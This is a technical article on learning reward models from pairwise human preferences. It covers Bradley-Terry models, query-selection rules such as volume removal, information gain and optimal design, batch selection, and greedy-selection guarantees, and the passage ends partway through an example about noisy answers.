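# Query efficiency versus expressiveness in learned reward models

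## Learning a reward from comparisons

A reward model is a function that assigns higher numbers to behaviour a person likes better. Engineers use reward models to train robots and language models on goals that nobody can write down as a formula. A common way to build one is to show people pairs of behaviours, ask which they prefer, and fit the function to their answers. Each question takes up somebody's time, but it is hard to ask only a few and still fit a function flexible enough to match people's preferences.

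A passenger's own driving is a poor guide to how an autonomous car should drive, because people tend to want the car to be more timid than they are, as Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues note from earlier research (*Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning and Optimization*, 2023). Asking for a score helps little, because people find it hard to put a number on a manoeuvre. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues therefore asked people only which of two simulated trajectories they preferred (*Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, 2017). Bıyık and Sadigh later had ten people answer 150 such questions (*Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, 2018). About 70 answers were enough for safe and sensible driving in their scenario, where the speed was constant and the program controlled only the steering.

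Seventy questions is tolerable, but the program had only four numbers to learn, one each for lane keeping, speed, heading and avoiding collisions, and a question takes far longer on other machines. In *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, Park and Collins (2026) work on assistive devices such as exoskeletons. They allow two minutes per question because the user must try each new setting before comparing it with the previous one.

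### From rewards to answers

The behaviour in a question can be a trajectory, which is the sequence of states and actions a robot goes through over a fixed time. It can also be a text that a language model writes in response to a prompt. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example in which the prompt asks who the South African president is. The person preferred a response that names Cyril Ramaphosa and recommends checking a recent source over one that is just "Jacob Zuma".

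The *reward function* R assigns a number to each behaviour. Nobody observes it directly. A *query* puts two behaviours, A and B, before a person and asks which one they prefer, and the *answer* is their choice. To work back from answers to R, a learning method needs an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

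If a patient overtaking manoeuvre has reward 2 and a hasty one has reward 1, the gap is 1, and the person picks the patient one with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹), about 0.73. A gap of 3 raises the probability to 0.95, and with no gap it is 0.5. Many papers multiply the gap by a constant, which is large for a consistent person and small for an erratic one. Fitting a reward model means searching for the reward function R that makes the person's actual answers most probable.

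Some papers, including the one by Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, use the probit model instead. It assumes normally distributed noise, so the probability of preferring A to B is Φ((R(A) − R(B)) / (√2·σ)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ sets the amount of noise. The model differs from Bradley-Terry only in the exact shape of its S-shaped curve, and the difference is slight. With σ = 1, a reward gap of 1 gives a probability of 0.76, compared with 0.73 under Bradley-Terry.

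Both formulas depend only on the difference R(A) − R(B), so adding 100 to every reward changes no probability and cannot be detected from any number of comparisons. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues remove this ambiguity by setting the reward of one arbitrary behaviour to zero. The ambiguity is greater for text because both responses belong to the same prompt, so any bonus that depends only on the prompt cancels out. The comparisons therefore cannot determine whether a good reply to one prompt is better than a good reply to another.

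### What one answer can teach

An answer has two possible outcomes, so it carries at most one bit of information. *APReL*, Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh's paper on a software library for these methods, gives the example of a car that either speeds up or slows down at an intersection. The choice between the two trajectories yields at most one bit, however much they differ. Ten answers can therefore separate at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 candidate reward functions. If ten levels for each of the car's four reward weights were precise enough, there would be 10,000 candidates, and no method of choosing questions could guarantee finding the right one with fewer than 14 answers.

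Noisy answers increase the number of comparisons needed. Suppose two equally probable candidate rewards remain, and one scores A 3 higher than B while the other scores B 3 higher than A. Before the person answers, both choices are equally likely, so the uncertainty about the answer is one bit. Knowing the right candidate would still leave 0.28 bits of uncertainty, because under Bradley-Terry the person goes against their own reward about 5% of the time. The other 0.72 bits are the *information gain*, the expected reduction in uncertainty about the reward from one answer. If the difference is only 1 in each direction, the gain drops to 0.16 bits. If both candidates score A 3 higher, the gain is zero, because the answer cannot favour either candidate over the other.

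A good query is easy for the person to answer, but the remaining candidate reward functions differ strongly in the answers they predict. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) chooses queries by balancing how informative an answer would be against how easily the person can give it.

### The reward class

The number of answers a method needs depends heavily on which reward functions it can represent. This set of functions is the method's *reward class*, and the range of preferences they can match is the class's *expressiveness*. *Query efficiency* is a property of the whole procedure, and it is higher when the procedure needs fewer answered queries to reach a given quality of reward model.

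The most common small class of reward functions uses *features*, which are numbers that a program computes from a behaviour, such as average speed or the smallest distance to another car. A linear reward is a weighted sum of features, so only the weights have to be learned. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues illustrate the limits of this with a robot that plays mini-golf towards eight targets, which the player may value in any order. The speed and angle of the shot determine where the ball goes, but a weighted sum of speed and angle cannot produce every possible order of the targets. A nonlinear reward could do so using only those two features, while a linear reward would need extra ones, such as the distance to every target.

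Whether a reward is linear therefore depends on the features. Liu and colleagues make the same point for text, though less directly. A language model turns a prompt and response into a long list of numbers (4,096 in the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA), and a weighted sum of those numbers is also a linear reward. Developers can fit the weights by logistic regression on the difference between the lists for the two responses being compared. In practice, they usually train the whole network along with the weights, which makes the class of possible rewards far larger.

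### The query loop

A program that chooses its queries needs more than a single best guess at R. It keeps a *posterior*, a probability distribution over the reward functions in the class, given the answers so far. From there it runs in a loop:

1. Score the candidate queries with a *selection rule*, such as information gain under the current posterior. (Papers call the rule an acquisition function.)
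2. Put the query with the highest score to the person.
3. Multiply the probability of each reward function by the probability which that function gave to the person's actual answer, rescale so that the total is 1, and start again.

In the example with two candidates that disagree by 3, one answer moves the odds from 50:50 to about 95:5. Real reward classes contain infinitely many functions, so programs use a random sample from the posterior; Bıyık and Sadigh drew 1,000 weight vectors. Programs also look only one query ahead, because planning the best sequence of queries is NP-hard and becomes impractical as the problem grows.

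Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, ran a current version of the loop with a simulated robot arm that carries a cup of coffee past a laptop and a person. The reward was linear, the selection rule was information gain, and the program drew a new sample from the posterior after every answer. Twelve participants answered ten queries per task. With so few answers, the starting distribution matters a good deal. The team started from demonstrations, which tend to mislead about features the demonstrator was not attending to. In simulation, erasing the initial beliefs about those features and pushing the weights of irrelevant ones towards zero raised the quality of the learned reward by 13.0% after five queries, compared with starting the same loop from the raw demonstrations.

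The candidates in step 1 can be constructed or drawn from a fixed pool. Sadigh and colleagues constructed each query by using an optimiser to search the continuous space of possible controls for the most informative pair of trajectories, subject to the physics of the car. With a pool, a thousand recorded trajectories give 499,500 pairs, which a program can score without solving a new optimisation problem for each query. A pool is the natural choice for text, because a language model can write many responses in advance.

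Selecting queries from a pool limits the learner to what the pool contains, and a pool of random movements contains mostly uninformative queries. When queries are constructed instead, the optimiser can get stuck on a mediocre pair of movements. Bıyık and Sadigh suspect that this happened in two of their five simulated tasks, where constructed queries were less informative than they should have been.

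Every step of the loop relies on the posterior, which is harder to represent for some reward classes than for others. With four weights, a Gaussian approximation needs four means and a 4-by-4 covariance matrix. For a neural network, the matrix grows with the square of the number of parameters, as Zhou and Biyik (2026) explain in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*. The networks in their main experiments had only two hidden layers of 64 units, but the covariance matrix for the 4,096 connections between those layers alone has almost 17 million entries. For a reward model with billions of parameters, the matrix is too large to store, let alone update after every answer.

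A small class of reward functions gives a posterior that a program can sample and update accurately enough to choose good queries, but the person's preferences may lie outside the class. A network can represent those preferences, but its users have to approximate the posterior, for example by training several networks and treating their disagreement as uncertainty. If the approximation is bad, the scores in step 1 are bad too, and choosing queries may work no better than drawing them at random.

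### Three quantities to keep apart

Papers may call a method efficient because it needs few answers even with random queries, because it needs far fewer answers when it chooses its queries, or because it computes each query quickly. A method can do well on one of these and badly on another.

Park and Collins simulated 30 users with nonlinear preferences over eight measured outcomes, and counted the queries needed before the learned reward mispredicted only 10% of new comparisons. Random querying took 958 queries, choosing by information gain took 563, and their own selection rule took 413. At two minutes per query, their rule would save a user 18.2 hours compared with random querying, but answering the remaining queries would still take nearly 14 hours.

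Both figures depend on the experimental setup. On comparisons where one option was clearly better, about 50 well-chosen queries reached the same 10% error. With more outcomes to weigh, information gain lost its advantage over random querying, and at the highest number tested it needed more queries. The reward class matters even more. When Park and Collins substituted a linear reward, the error levelled off above 10% even under their best selection rule, so there is no number of answers to report for that class at that target. They had built the users to be nonlinear, so the result doesn't show how often real people are.

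The saving from choosing queries is hard to measure fairly. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues warn that random querying can appear as good as chosen queries, or better, if the test comparisons consist mostly of dull trajectories like those that fill a randomly generated pool, so they deliberately used a varied test set. A good result with chosen queries may also come partly from the learning method. When Zhou and Biyik compared ways of tracking a network's uncertainty over 60 answers, their own method matched or beat the alternatives with both random and chosen queries, so some of its advantage came from how it learned from each answer.

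The person also has to wait while the program computes each query or batch. In the driving task of Bıyık and Sadigh, constructing one query at a time took 79.2 seconds per query, while selecting batches of ten from a pool of 500,000 ready-made pairs took about 5.5 seconds per query. Batches waste some questions, however, because the program picks all ten before it sees any of the answers. Which method is faster overall depends on how long people take to answer. If an answer takes 20 seconds, a constructed query takes about 99 seconds in all and a batch query about 26, so construction saves time only if it needs no more than roughly a quarter as many queries. If an answer takes two minutes, as on an exoskeleton, construction saves time if it cuts the number of queries by a little over a third.

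## Choosing the next query when the reward is linear

A linear reward gives behaviour A the value R(A) = w·φ(A), where φ(A) is the list of A's feature values, w is a list of weights of the same length, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (Sadigh, 2017), a doctoral thesis that includes the driving work of Sadigh and colleagues, uses five features: closeness to the edge of the road, to the lane boundaries and to the other car, the squared gap between the car's speed and the speed limit, and the alignment of the car's heading with the road. The program computes each feature at every time step and adds up the values over the trajectory. Five numbers therefore describe each trajectory, and the program has five weights to learn.

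### What an answer rules out

For a linear reward, the gap R(A) − R(B), which determines how likely each answer is, equals w·(φ(A) − φ(B)). The feature difference φ(A) − φ(B) is often written ψ. Once the program has ψ, it no longer needs the trajectories, so two different pairs of manoeuvres with the same ψ provide the same information about w.

Suppose a car has only two features, speed and clearance from other cars, and trajectory A is 2 units faster than B but leaves 1 unit less clearance. Then ψ = (2, −1). Someone with weights (0.6, 0.6) has a reward gap of 2 × 0.6 − 0.6 = 0.6 and prefers A, while someone with weights (0.3, 0.9) has a gap of −0.3 and prefers B. The gap is zero when the clearance weight is exactly twice the speed weight, so a perfectly consistent person who picks B must weight clearance more than twice as heavily as speed.

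With two features, that border is a straight line through the origin, at right angles to ψ, on a graph with one axis per weight. With three features it is a plane, and with more it is a hyperplane. A noiseless answer rules out the weights on one side. Each further query adds another plane through the origin, and the remaining weights form a narrowing cone. The answers don't determine the length of w, because doubling every weight changes no preference, so Sadigh and colleagues only consider weight vectors of length 1 or less.

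Real answers are noisy, so the program reweights the two sides instead of deleting one. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an answer of A multiplies the probability of each w by 1/(1 + exp(−w·ψ)). In the example, this factor is 0.65 for the weights (0.6, 0.6) and 0.43 for (0.3, 0.9). If the person answers by mistake, later answers can still correct the error. With noise, the length of w matters because longer weight vectors describe a more consistent person. Capping the length at 1 therefore limits how consistent the modeled person can be. For ψ = (2, −1), no permitted w makes either answer more than about 90% probable.

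### Why the program can sample the posterior

After n answers, the posterior is the starting distribution multiplied by n such factors. The logarithm of each factor is a concave function of w, meaning that a straight line between two points on its graph never rises above the graph. The logarithm of the product is the sum of these functions, and a sum of concave functions is concave. A uniform starting distribution over the permitted ball of weights preserves this property because the ball contains the straight line between any two of its points. The posterior is therefore *log-concave* after any number of answers, including contradictory ones, so it has a single peak or a single flat top.

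This matters because the program uses a random sample from the posterior. Sadigh draws it with a Metropolis algorithm, a random walk through the space of weights. The algorithm proposes a small random step from its current position. It always accepts a step to a more probable w, and it accepts a step to a less probable one with a probability equal to the new w's probability divided by the current one's. In the long run, the points along the walk are a sample from the posterior. Because the algorithm uses only ratios, the program never has to compute the total under the whole distribution, which takes a lot of computation in many dimensions.

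If a distribution has several separate peaks, the random walk can stay near one and miss the rest, so the sample shows far less uncertainty than there is. A log-concave posterior has only one peak, and algorithms exist that can sample from it in time that grows only polynomially with the number of weights. This argument requires the reward gap to be linear in the weights, but the features can be arbitrarily complicated. Even if the linear model is wrong and no weights fit the person, the posterior still has one peak, though not at their actual reward.

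Sadigh simplifies the update further by replacing the Bradley-Terry factor with min(1, exp(w·ψ)) for an answer of A. This leaves the density unchanged on the chosen side of the plane and shrinks it on the other side exponentially with the size of the contradiction. The new factor is also log-concave and always reaches its maximum at w = 0, so the walk can start there without a search for the peak. The update loses some detail, because weights that only just agree with the answer now get the same factor as weights that agree strongly.

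The other advantage of linearity is that scoring a candidate behaviour under a sampled w takes only a few multiplications. Bıyık and Sadigh computed ψ once for each of the 500,000 pairs in their pool and reused the list for every query and experiment, since an answer changes only the 1,000 sampled weight vectors. With four features, computing the reward gap of every pair under every sample takes two billion multiplications, which a modern computer can do easily. These gaps are enough to compute all the probabilities that a selection rule needs.

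### Volume removal

Every answer multiplies the posterior by factors of at most 1, so before the program rescales it, its total has dropped below 1. Sadigh and colleagues treat this drop as the volume of reward functions that the answer removes, and they choose the query that removes the most. If the person picks A, the part that remains is the average of P(A | w) over the sampled weights. That average is simply P(A), the program's own forecast that the person will pick A. The answer A removes 1 − P(A), the answer B removes 1 − P(B), and the rule maximises the smaller of the two:

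score = min{1 − P(A), 1 − P(B)}

The two forecasts add up to 1, so the score can't exceed 0.5, which it reaches when the forecasts are equal. Without noise, the rule selects the plane that splits the set of remaining weights in half. Using the smaller volume guards against the less helpful answer, but it doesn't change which query is chosen, because Sadigh shows that the expected volume removed is 2·P(A)·P(B), which is largest for the same query. There is also a bound on how far greedy selection by this rule can fall behind the best possible strategy.

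To construct a query, the program searches over the starting positions, the other car's movements and the controls. Both trajectories must share the same start and movements of the other car. The sampled score is a smooth function of all these quantities, so a standard gradient-based optimiser can increase it.

Sadigh tested the method on a simulated person with known weights, and measured the average cosine of the angle between the sampled weights and the true ones. This *alignment* starts at 0, when the sampled weights point in all directions equally, and reaches 1 when they all point in the true direction. One baseline, which had no active selection, drew two weight vectors from the current posterior and showed the best trajectory for each. This is a stronger baseline than random querying, because both trajectories are sensible driving and depend on the posterior. The other baseline used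 volume removal but picked from a fixed sample of queries. The full method learned faster than both, and with 2,000 paired measurements neither difference was due to chance (t = 122 against the first baseline, t = 35 against the second). The t values grow with the number of measurements, so they give little indication of how many fewer queries a user would have to answer. After 200 queries, the posterior had settled close to the true weights.

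Sadigh also let each method choose ψ directly, whether or not any car could drive two trajectories with that feature difference. Active selection still helped, but constructing queries no longer beat choosing them from the fixed sample. A sample can easily cover a space of five feature differences, but covering all the ways to steer and accelerate is much harder, so the optimiser is more useful there. The advantage of constructing queries therefore depends on how well a pool covers the feature differences that real trajectories can produce, and a large pool may be enough when there are few features.

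In the user study, each person answered ten queries, and the program started from a reference distribution over the weights instead of a uniform one. Participants then rated, on a seven-point scale, the driving from their learned weights and from slightly and heavily altered versions of them. They preferred the driving from the learned weights. However, most of them ended up with very similar weights, so the study does not show that the method can tailor a car's driving to its owner. Sadigh attributes the similarity to the features and the simulator. The shared starting distribution may also have contributed, because ten answers carry at most ten bits and cannot move anyone's estimated weights very far from it.

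### A perfect score for a useless query

Volume removal has a flaw that the driving experiments did not expose. If the program shows the same trajectory twice, ψ is zero and every weight vector gives each option a probability of 0.5. The forecast is then exactly even, so the query gets the highest possible score. But the program learns nothing from the answer, which removes half of the volume by halving the probability of every w, and rescaling restores the original posterior.

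*Asking Easy Questions* contains the proof, which also covers queries with more than two options. With K options, the expected volume removed is at most 1 − 1/K, and K copies of one trajectory reach that limit. The rule had worked in practice because the optimiser usually stops at a local maximum of the score, where the two trajectories differ. A better optimiser would have made the method worse by finding the worthless query at the global maximum more often.

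Even if a program forbids pairs of identical trajectories, the volume removal score still favours pairs that are nearly identical. If the program predicts an 80% chance that the person will choose A, for example, making the two trajectories more alike improves the score because it moves all the probabilities towards 0.5. *Asking Easy Questions* gives the example of a household robot learning how fast to reach for a plate. The person's favourite speed is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10 metres per second. Volume removal can lead the robot to offer a choice between 4.9 and 5.1. This comparison splits the range at 5, as it should, but hardly anyone can tell the two speeds apart. If people prefer whichever speed is closer to their favourite, comparing 2 with 8 also splits the range at 5 and is far easier to answer.

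The direction of ψ determines where the plane cuts, and its length determines how sure the person is about which side they are on. Volume removal favors queries that cut evenly, but does not consider the length of ψ.

### Information gain

Information gain corrects this. Formally, it is the entropy of the posterior now minus its expected entropy after the answer, where entropy is the usual measure of uncertainty in bits. Computing the entropy of a distribution over many weights is awkward, but the same quantity has an equivalent form that involves only the answer:

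information gain = H(answer) − average over w of H(answer | w)

For a question with two possible answers, the entropy H is −p·log₂p − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p), where p is the probability of one of them. It is 1 bit at p = 0.5 and falls to zero as p approaches 0 or 1. H(answer) measures the uncertainty in the program's forecast of the person's choice. H(answer | w) measures how unsure a person with weights w would be about their choice, and the formula subtracts its average over the sampled weights. A question therefore scores high only if the program cannot predict the answer but the person can answer with confidence. The formula needs the same sampled probabilities as volume removal, so it takes about as much computing.

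A posterior of four equally probable weight vectors is enough to see the difference. The table gives the probability that a person with each weight vector would choose the first option in each of four possible queries.

| Query | Probability of the first option under the four weight vectors | Volume removal score | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same behaviour twice | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 |
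| Slight difference, even split | 0.6, 0.6, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| Clear difference, even split | 0.95, 0.95, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Clear difference, uneven split | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.56 |

Volume removal ties the top three queries because each has a forecast of 0.5, the average of its four probabilities. H(answer) is also 1 bit for all three. Subtracting the person's own uncertainty from H(answer) gives the information gain. When the query shows the same behaviour twice, the person's uncertainty is 1 bit, so the gain is zero. With a clear difference and an even split, the person's uncertainty is 0.29 bits, so the gain is 0.71 bits.

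Updating the posterior gives the same figure. With four equally probable candidates, the uncertainty is 2 bits. If the person chooses the first option in the query with the clear, even split, the candidates' probabilities become 0.475, 0.475, 0.025 and 0.025, and the uncertainty falls by 0.71 bits to 1.29. The bottom row shows the more serious failure of volume removal, which scores the uneven query below the pair of identical behaviours even though the uneven query provides more than half a bit of information.

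*Asking Easy Questions* compared the two rules on four simulated tasks: an abstract linear system, a car, a robot that tosses objects into baskets, and a Fetch robot arm that reaches past obstacles. The team drew 100 random weight vectors per task, and both rules chose from 500,000 pre-generated queries. Information gain learned faster on every task. The simulated users also made fewer mistakes with it than with volume removal, especially early on, and slightly fewer than with random querying.

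Fifteen people then tried the car and the tossing robot, and twelve tried the physical Fetch. Each answered 30 questions, 15 from each rule in random order, without knowing which rule had produced each one. They rated the questions chosen by information gain as easier in all three settings. With volume removal, they more often reported that they could not tell the two options apart, and the difference was statistically significant for the car and the tossing robot. At the end, participants in those two settings saw the best trajectory according to each set of learned weights and preferred the one from information gain. The comparison between the rules was fair, but both would likely perform worse in a real product, because participants had first ranked the features by importance to make their answers more consistent, and few users would do that.

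Another remedy is to let people answer "About Equal". The extended model has a threshold δ, the smallest reward gap that a person notices. With δ = 1, which the simulations used, two identical options have probabilities of 0.27 each, and "About Equal" has 0.46. Because the three answers are not equally likely, volume removal no longer gives identical options the top score. At δ = 0.69, however, all three answers have a probability of one third, and identical options get the top score again. In the experiments of *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), the third answer greatly improved volume removal, but information gain still converged faster.

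Bıyık and colleagues include both rules in their APReL library, along with alternatives from other groups. Katz, Le Bihan and Kochenderfer dealt with the near-identical trajectories by adding a measure of disagreement to the objective. Wilde, Kulić and Smith aimed instead to find the best behaviour without necessarily learning the whole reward. Their rule shows the best trajectory for each of two candidate weight vectors, and favours pairs for which acting on the wrong candidate would lose the most reward. This avoids questions about weights that don't affect the robot's behaviour.

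Measuring queries in bits also gives a natural stopping point. *Asking Easy Questions* subtracts a penalty from each query's information gain and proves that, under this objective, the program should stop exactly when the best remaining query has a negative score. If the demand on the user's patience is valued at 0.05 bits, the query with the slight difference in the table is not worth asking. Someone still has to choose the penalty, and the team did so by finding where alignment levelled off for 100 simulated users, then tested it on 100 others.

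The cost function can also account for difficulty that the answer model misses. Under Bradley-Terry, a question is easy whenever the reward gap is large, but a person may struggle to compare two trajectories that differ in speed, heading and clearance. The team's cost function therefore favours queries in which one feature differs much more than the rest. The estimate of information gain also depends on the model of how people choose, so if that model overestimates their consistency, the program will overvalue its questions.

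According to Bıyık's thesis, *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), a robot that learns from both demonstrations and comparisons it selects should learn from the demonstrations first. It can then select comparisons that address whatever the demonstrations left uncertain.

### Optimal design

Volume removal and information gain both need an up-to-date posterior. *Optimal design*, an older approach from statistics, can choose all the queries before the first answer arrives, because for a linear reward the feature differences largely determine how precisely the weights can be estimated from a set of answers.

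The program builds an information matrix V by adding ψψᵀ over the chosen queries. For each query, ψψᵀ is a square table whose entry in row j and column k is the product of the jth and kth entries of ψ. In the two-feature example, ψ = (2, −1) gives the rows (4, −2) and (−2, 1). The determinant of this matrix is zero because a single comparison gives no information about one direction in the space of weights. If the second query has ψ = (1, 1), the determinant of the sum is 9. If the second query nearly repeats the first, with ψ = (2, −0.9), the determinant is only 0.04.

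The plausible weights around the best estimate form an ellipsoid (here, an ellipse) whose volume is proportional to 1/√(det V). Choosing (1, 1) as the second query therefore leaves a region 15 times smaller than choosing the near-repeat. Maximising det V, which statisticians call D-optimal design, favours long feature differences that point in varied directions. A pair of identical behaviours adds nothing to V, so this method cannot have the flaw found in volume removal.

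*Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues, 2024) adapts this method to feedback on language model responses. In each query, a person ranks two or more possible answers to a question. The program computes how often to ask each question by maximising log det V, then draws questions at those frequencies and fits the weights once at the end. This optimisation problem is convex, so a standard solver finds the true maximum, whereas it can get stuck on a worse solution when it constructs trajectories.

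Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved that the design with the largest determinant also minimises the maximum uncertainty about any question in the pool, so it doesn't gain precision on common questions by neglecting rare ones. Their theorem also guarantees an optimal design with at most d(d + 1)/2 different questions, where d is the number of features. With four features, that is at most ten questions, even if the pool contains a million. Mukherjee and colleagues extend the theorem from single items to lists.

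Uniform sampling can do much worse than the optimal design. Suppose only one pair in a pool of 1,000 provides any information about a certain feature. Uniform sampling selects that pair once per 1,000 queries on average, so the estimate of the feature's weight stays poor for a long time. If all the other pairs are copies of a single comparison, the optimal design devotes half of the queries to the informative pair. Mukherjee and colleagues use such a pool as their counterexample to uniform sampling. Their method also made fewer ranking errors than the baselines on existing question-answering data.

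The design can ignore the answers only because Mukherjee and colleagues drop a factor from the information matrix. Under Bradley-Terry, the exact matrix multiplies each ψψᵀ by P(A | w)·P(B | w) for the true w, which nobody knows in advance. This product is 0.25 when both answers are equally likely and close to zero when one is almost certain. Dropping it does limited harm here because they also assume that the weights and each item's features have length at most 1, which keeps every reward gap to at most 2 and the product between about 0.1 and 0.25. With larger gaps, the design could use many queries on pairs where everyone gives the same answer.

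A fixed design also keeps querying every direction after the answers have settled some of them. It often repeats the same question many times, assuming that the noise in each answer is independent. That is plausible for a crowd of annotators, but less so for one person, who may remember their earlier answer. The method therefore suits a company sending thousands of comparisons to many people at once better than a robot learning its owner's preferences.

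### Choosing queries in batches

Batch selection is a compromise between updating after every answer and fixing all the queries in advance. The program uses the current posterior to choose, say, ten queries, then collects all ten answers before drawing new samples. Taking the ten highest-scoring queries from the pool works badly because they tend to be nearly identical.

For the posterior of four weight vectors, the query with probabilities 0.95, 0.95, 0.05 and 0.05 provides 0.71 bits. Including it twice in a batch provides only 0.88 bits in total, because the second answer just double-checks the first. Another query, with probabilities 0.95, 0.05, 0.95 and 0.05, also provides 0.71 bits on its own, but it splits the candidates differently, so the two queries together provide 1.43 bits. Finding the best batch exactly would require considering every combination of queries and answers, which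 is far too slow, so programs use shortcuts that look for queries with high scores and different ψ.

Bıyık and Sadigh first narrow the 500,000 pairs to the 200 highest-scoring. One method sorts their feature differences into ten clusters and takes the most central query from each. A variant uses only queries on the outer boundary of the 200 points, where they lie further apart. The third method, *successive elimination*, finds the two queries closest together, deletes the lower-scoring one, and repeats until ten remain. It always keeps the highest-scoring query, so a version of the guarantee for one-at-a-time selection still holds.

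*Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (Biyik, Anari and Sadigh, 2024) replaced volume removal with information gain and introduced a method based on determinantal point processes. These are probability distributions that give each set of items a probability proportional to a determinant. As in optimal design, the determinant is large when the vectors in the set are long and point in different directions. Scaling each query's vector by how informative the query is therefore favors batches that are informative and varied. In the paper's simulations, this method performed best of the batch methods tested.

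Batching queries in tens saves time because drawing new posterior samples and searching for queries, which are both slow, happen only once every ten answers. This and the use of a ready-made pool both contributed to the shorter waits that Bıyık and Sadigh measured. Several people who share the same preferences can also answer different parts of a batch at the same time, which is impossible when each query depends on the previous answer. Biyik and colleagues report that participants in an earlier study of one-at-a-time selection complained that it was slow.

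Asking queries in batches saves time but requires more answers. The guarantee for successive elimination assumes the worst case, in which only the best query in each batch removes any volume, so it allows for ten times as many answers with batches of ten. A varied batch should need far fewer extra answers than that. Batching should also add the most answers at the start, when each answer changes the posterior most, so a program that begins with small batches and enlarges them later could still save much of the time while needing fewer extra answers.

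## What is proved about query selection, and for which reward classes

Volume removal and information gain are both *greedy* rules, meaning that they choose each query without planning the ones after it. Nobody can check directly how much worse this is than planning the whole sequence, but proofs limit the gap. Some proofs hold for any reward class, some require a linear reward, and those for neural networks depend on quantities that can be small or very large.

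### The greedy guarantee

The oldest of these proofs relies on *submodularity*, or diminishing returns. A function f that gives each set of queries a value is submodular if a new query q adds at least as much to a small set S as to any larger set T that contains S:

f(S ∪ {q}) − f(S) ≥ f(T ∪ {q}) − f(T)

The information a set of answers provides about the reward behaves this way if each answer depends only on the reward and its own independent noise. In the batch example, a query provided 0.71 bits the first time and 0.17 more when the program repeated it.

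Suppose the best possible set of k queries would provide F bits, and a greedy program has collected f bits so far. If it also asked all k of those queries, it would have at least F bits, so together they would add at least F − f. With diminishing returns, they can't add more together than the sum of what each would add alone, so at least one of them would add (F − f)/k or more. The greedy program picks the most informative query available, so each query it asks closes at least 1/k of the gap between f and F. After n queries the gap is at most (1 − 1/k)ⁿ·F, which is less than e^(−n/k)·F.

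The result is usually stated for n = k·ln(1/ε), where n greedy queries provide at least a 1 − ε share of the information that the best sequence of k queries would. If the ten best queries would provide 6 bits, then ten greedy ones provide at least 3.8 bits and 23 provide at least 5.4. Golovin and Krause (2010) credit the original theorem to Nemhauser and colleagues, who published it in 1978, and *Asking Easy Questions* applies it to information gain. The theorem does not show that greedy selection beats random querying, which does just as well if every pair in the pool is equally informative.

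The proof in *Asking Easy Questions* assumes a finite set of queries and no sampling error. Programs violate both assumptions when they search a continuous space of trajectories and estimate each score from a sample of weight vectors. The guarantee still holds with twice as many queries if the program always finds a query with at least half of the best available gain, because each query then closes 1/(2k) of the gap instead of 1/k. The argument fails only if the optimiser sometimes returns a query with almost no gain when good ones exist.

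A more serious assumption is that the true reward lies inside the class. The program computes its bits from its own posterior, so the inequality holds even if no reward in the class fits the person. If the person cares about something that no feature measures, the posterior can still narrow to a single weight vector. The program will then have gained nearly all the available bits but learned the wrong reward.

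Volume removal has a similar guarantee on the volume removed. Bıyık and Sadigh state it without accounting for errors from sampling, non-convex optimisation or the simplified noise model. But the volume removed is a poor measure of a query's usefulness, because ten useless queries, each comparing two identical trajectories, would remove 99.9% of the volume.

### Queries that depend on earlier answers

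The theorem of Nemhauser and colleagues applies to sets of queries chosen without seeing any answers, but the query loop uses each answer to choose the next query. To cover this case, Golovin and Krause defined *adaptive submodularity*, which requires that the expected gain from a query never grow as more answers arrive, whatever those answers are.

Information gain does not meet this requirement. Suppose two candidate rewards remain with probabilities 0.95 and 0.05, and the person would choose A with probability 0.95 under the first and 0.05 under the second. The query is worth only 0.17 bits because the answer is already fairly predictable. If the person unexpectedly chooses B, the two candidates become equally probable, and the same query is now worth 0.71 bits, about four times as much. If the person chooses A, its value falls to 0.01 bits. The average over both answers is 0.08 bits,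 so returns diminish on average but not after every answer.

This gap between the two definitions is common. *Beyond Adaptive Submodularity* (2019) gives the example of someone who chooses advertisements one at a time and watches how each one spreads before choosing the next. Nguyen, Lee and Ye prove in *Near-optimal Adaptive Pool-based Active Learning with General Loss* that, because of this gap, greedily choosing the question with the most uncertain answer can collect an arbitrarily small share of the entropy that the best adaptive strategy collects. Their construction contains many distractors, whose answers are highly uncertain but reveal nothing about anything else, and one less uncertain item that shows where the informative questions are. The greedy rule keeps choosing distractors and never reaches that item.

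Part of the guarantee still holds, though, when the program is compared with a list of k queries fixed in advance. Whatever answers the program has already received, the list is worth no more than the sum of its queries taken singly, and the program picks a query worth at least as much as the best of them. The argument that each step closes 1/k of the gap therefore still works, on average over the answers. It fails only when the comparison is with a strategy that also adapts to answers, because that strategy's later queries may be worth more than any query available now. So submodularity is enough to prove that a greedy loop is never far behind the best fixed list, but not that it is never far behind the best adaptive strategy.

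Pairwise comparisons avoid this problem if the person never errs. With only two possible answers, the query with the largest information gain is then also the one that splits the remaining probability most evenly, and the probability removed is adaptively submodular. *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* (Golovin, Krause and Ray, 2010) gives the strongest bound known at the time. On average, greedy selection needs at most ln(1/p) + 1 times as many queries as the best strategy, where p is the starting probability of the least likely candidate. With 10,000 equally likely candidates, that factor is about 10. Guaranteeing anything better than a logarithmic factor is NP-hard.

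### Mistakes with a shared cause

Golovin and colleagues then show that noise can make greedy information gain fail badly. Their example is abstract, but it translates into a story about a person with one of 1,024 possible rewards. This person may have misread the instructions, with probability one half, and be choosing the worse option every time. The program has three kinds of query:

- One check query reveals whether the person misread the instructions.
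- Ten digit queries each give one binary digit of the reward's number, but the answer is reversed if the person misread.
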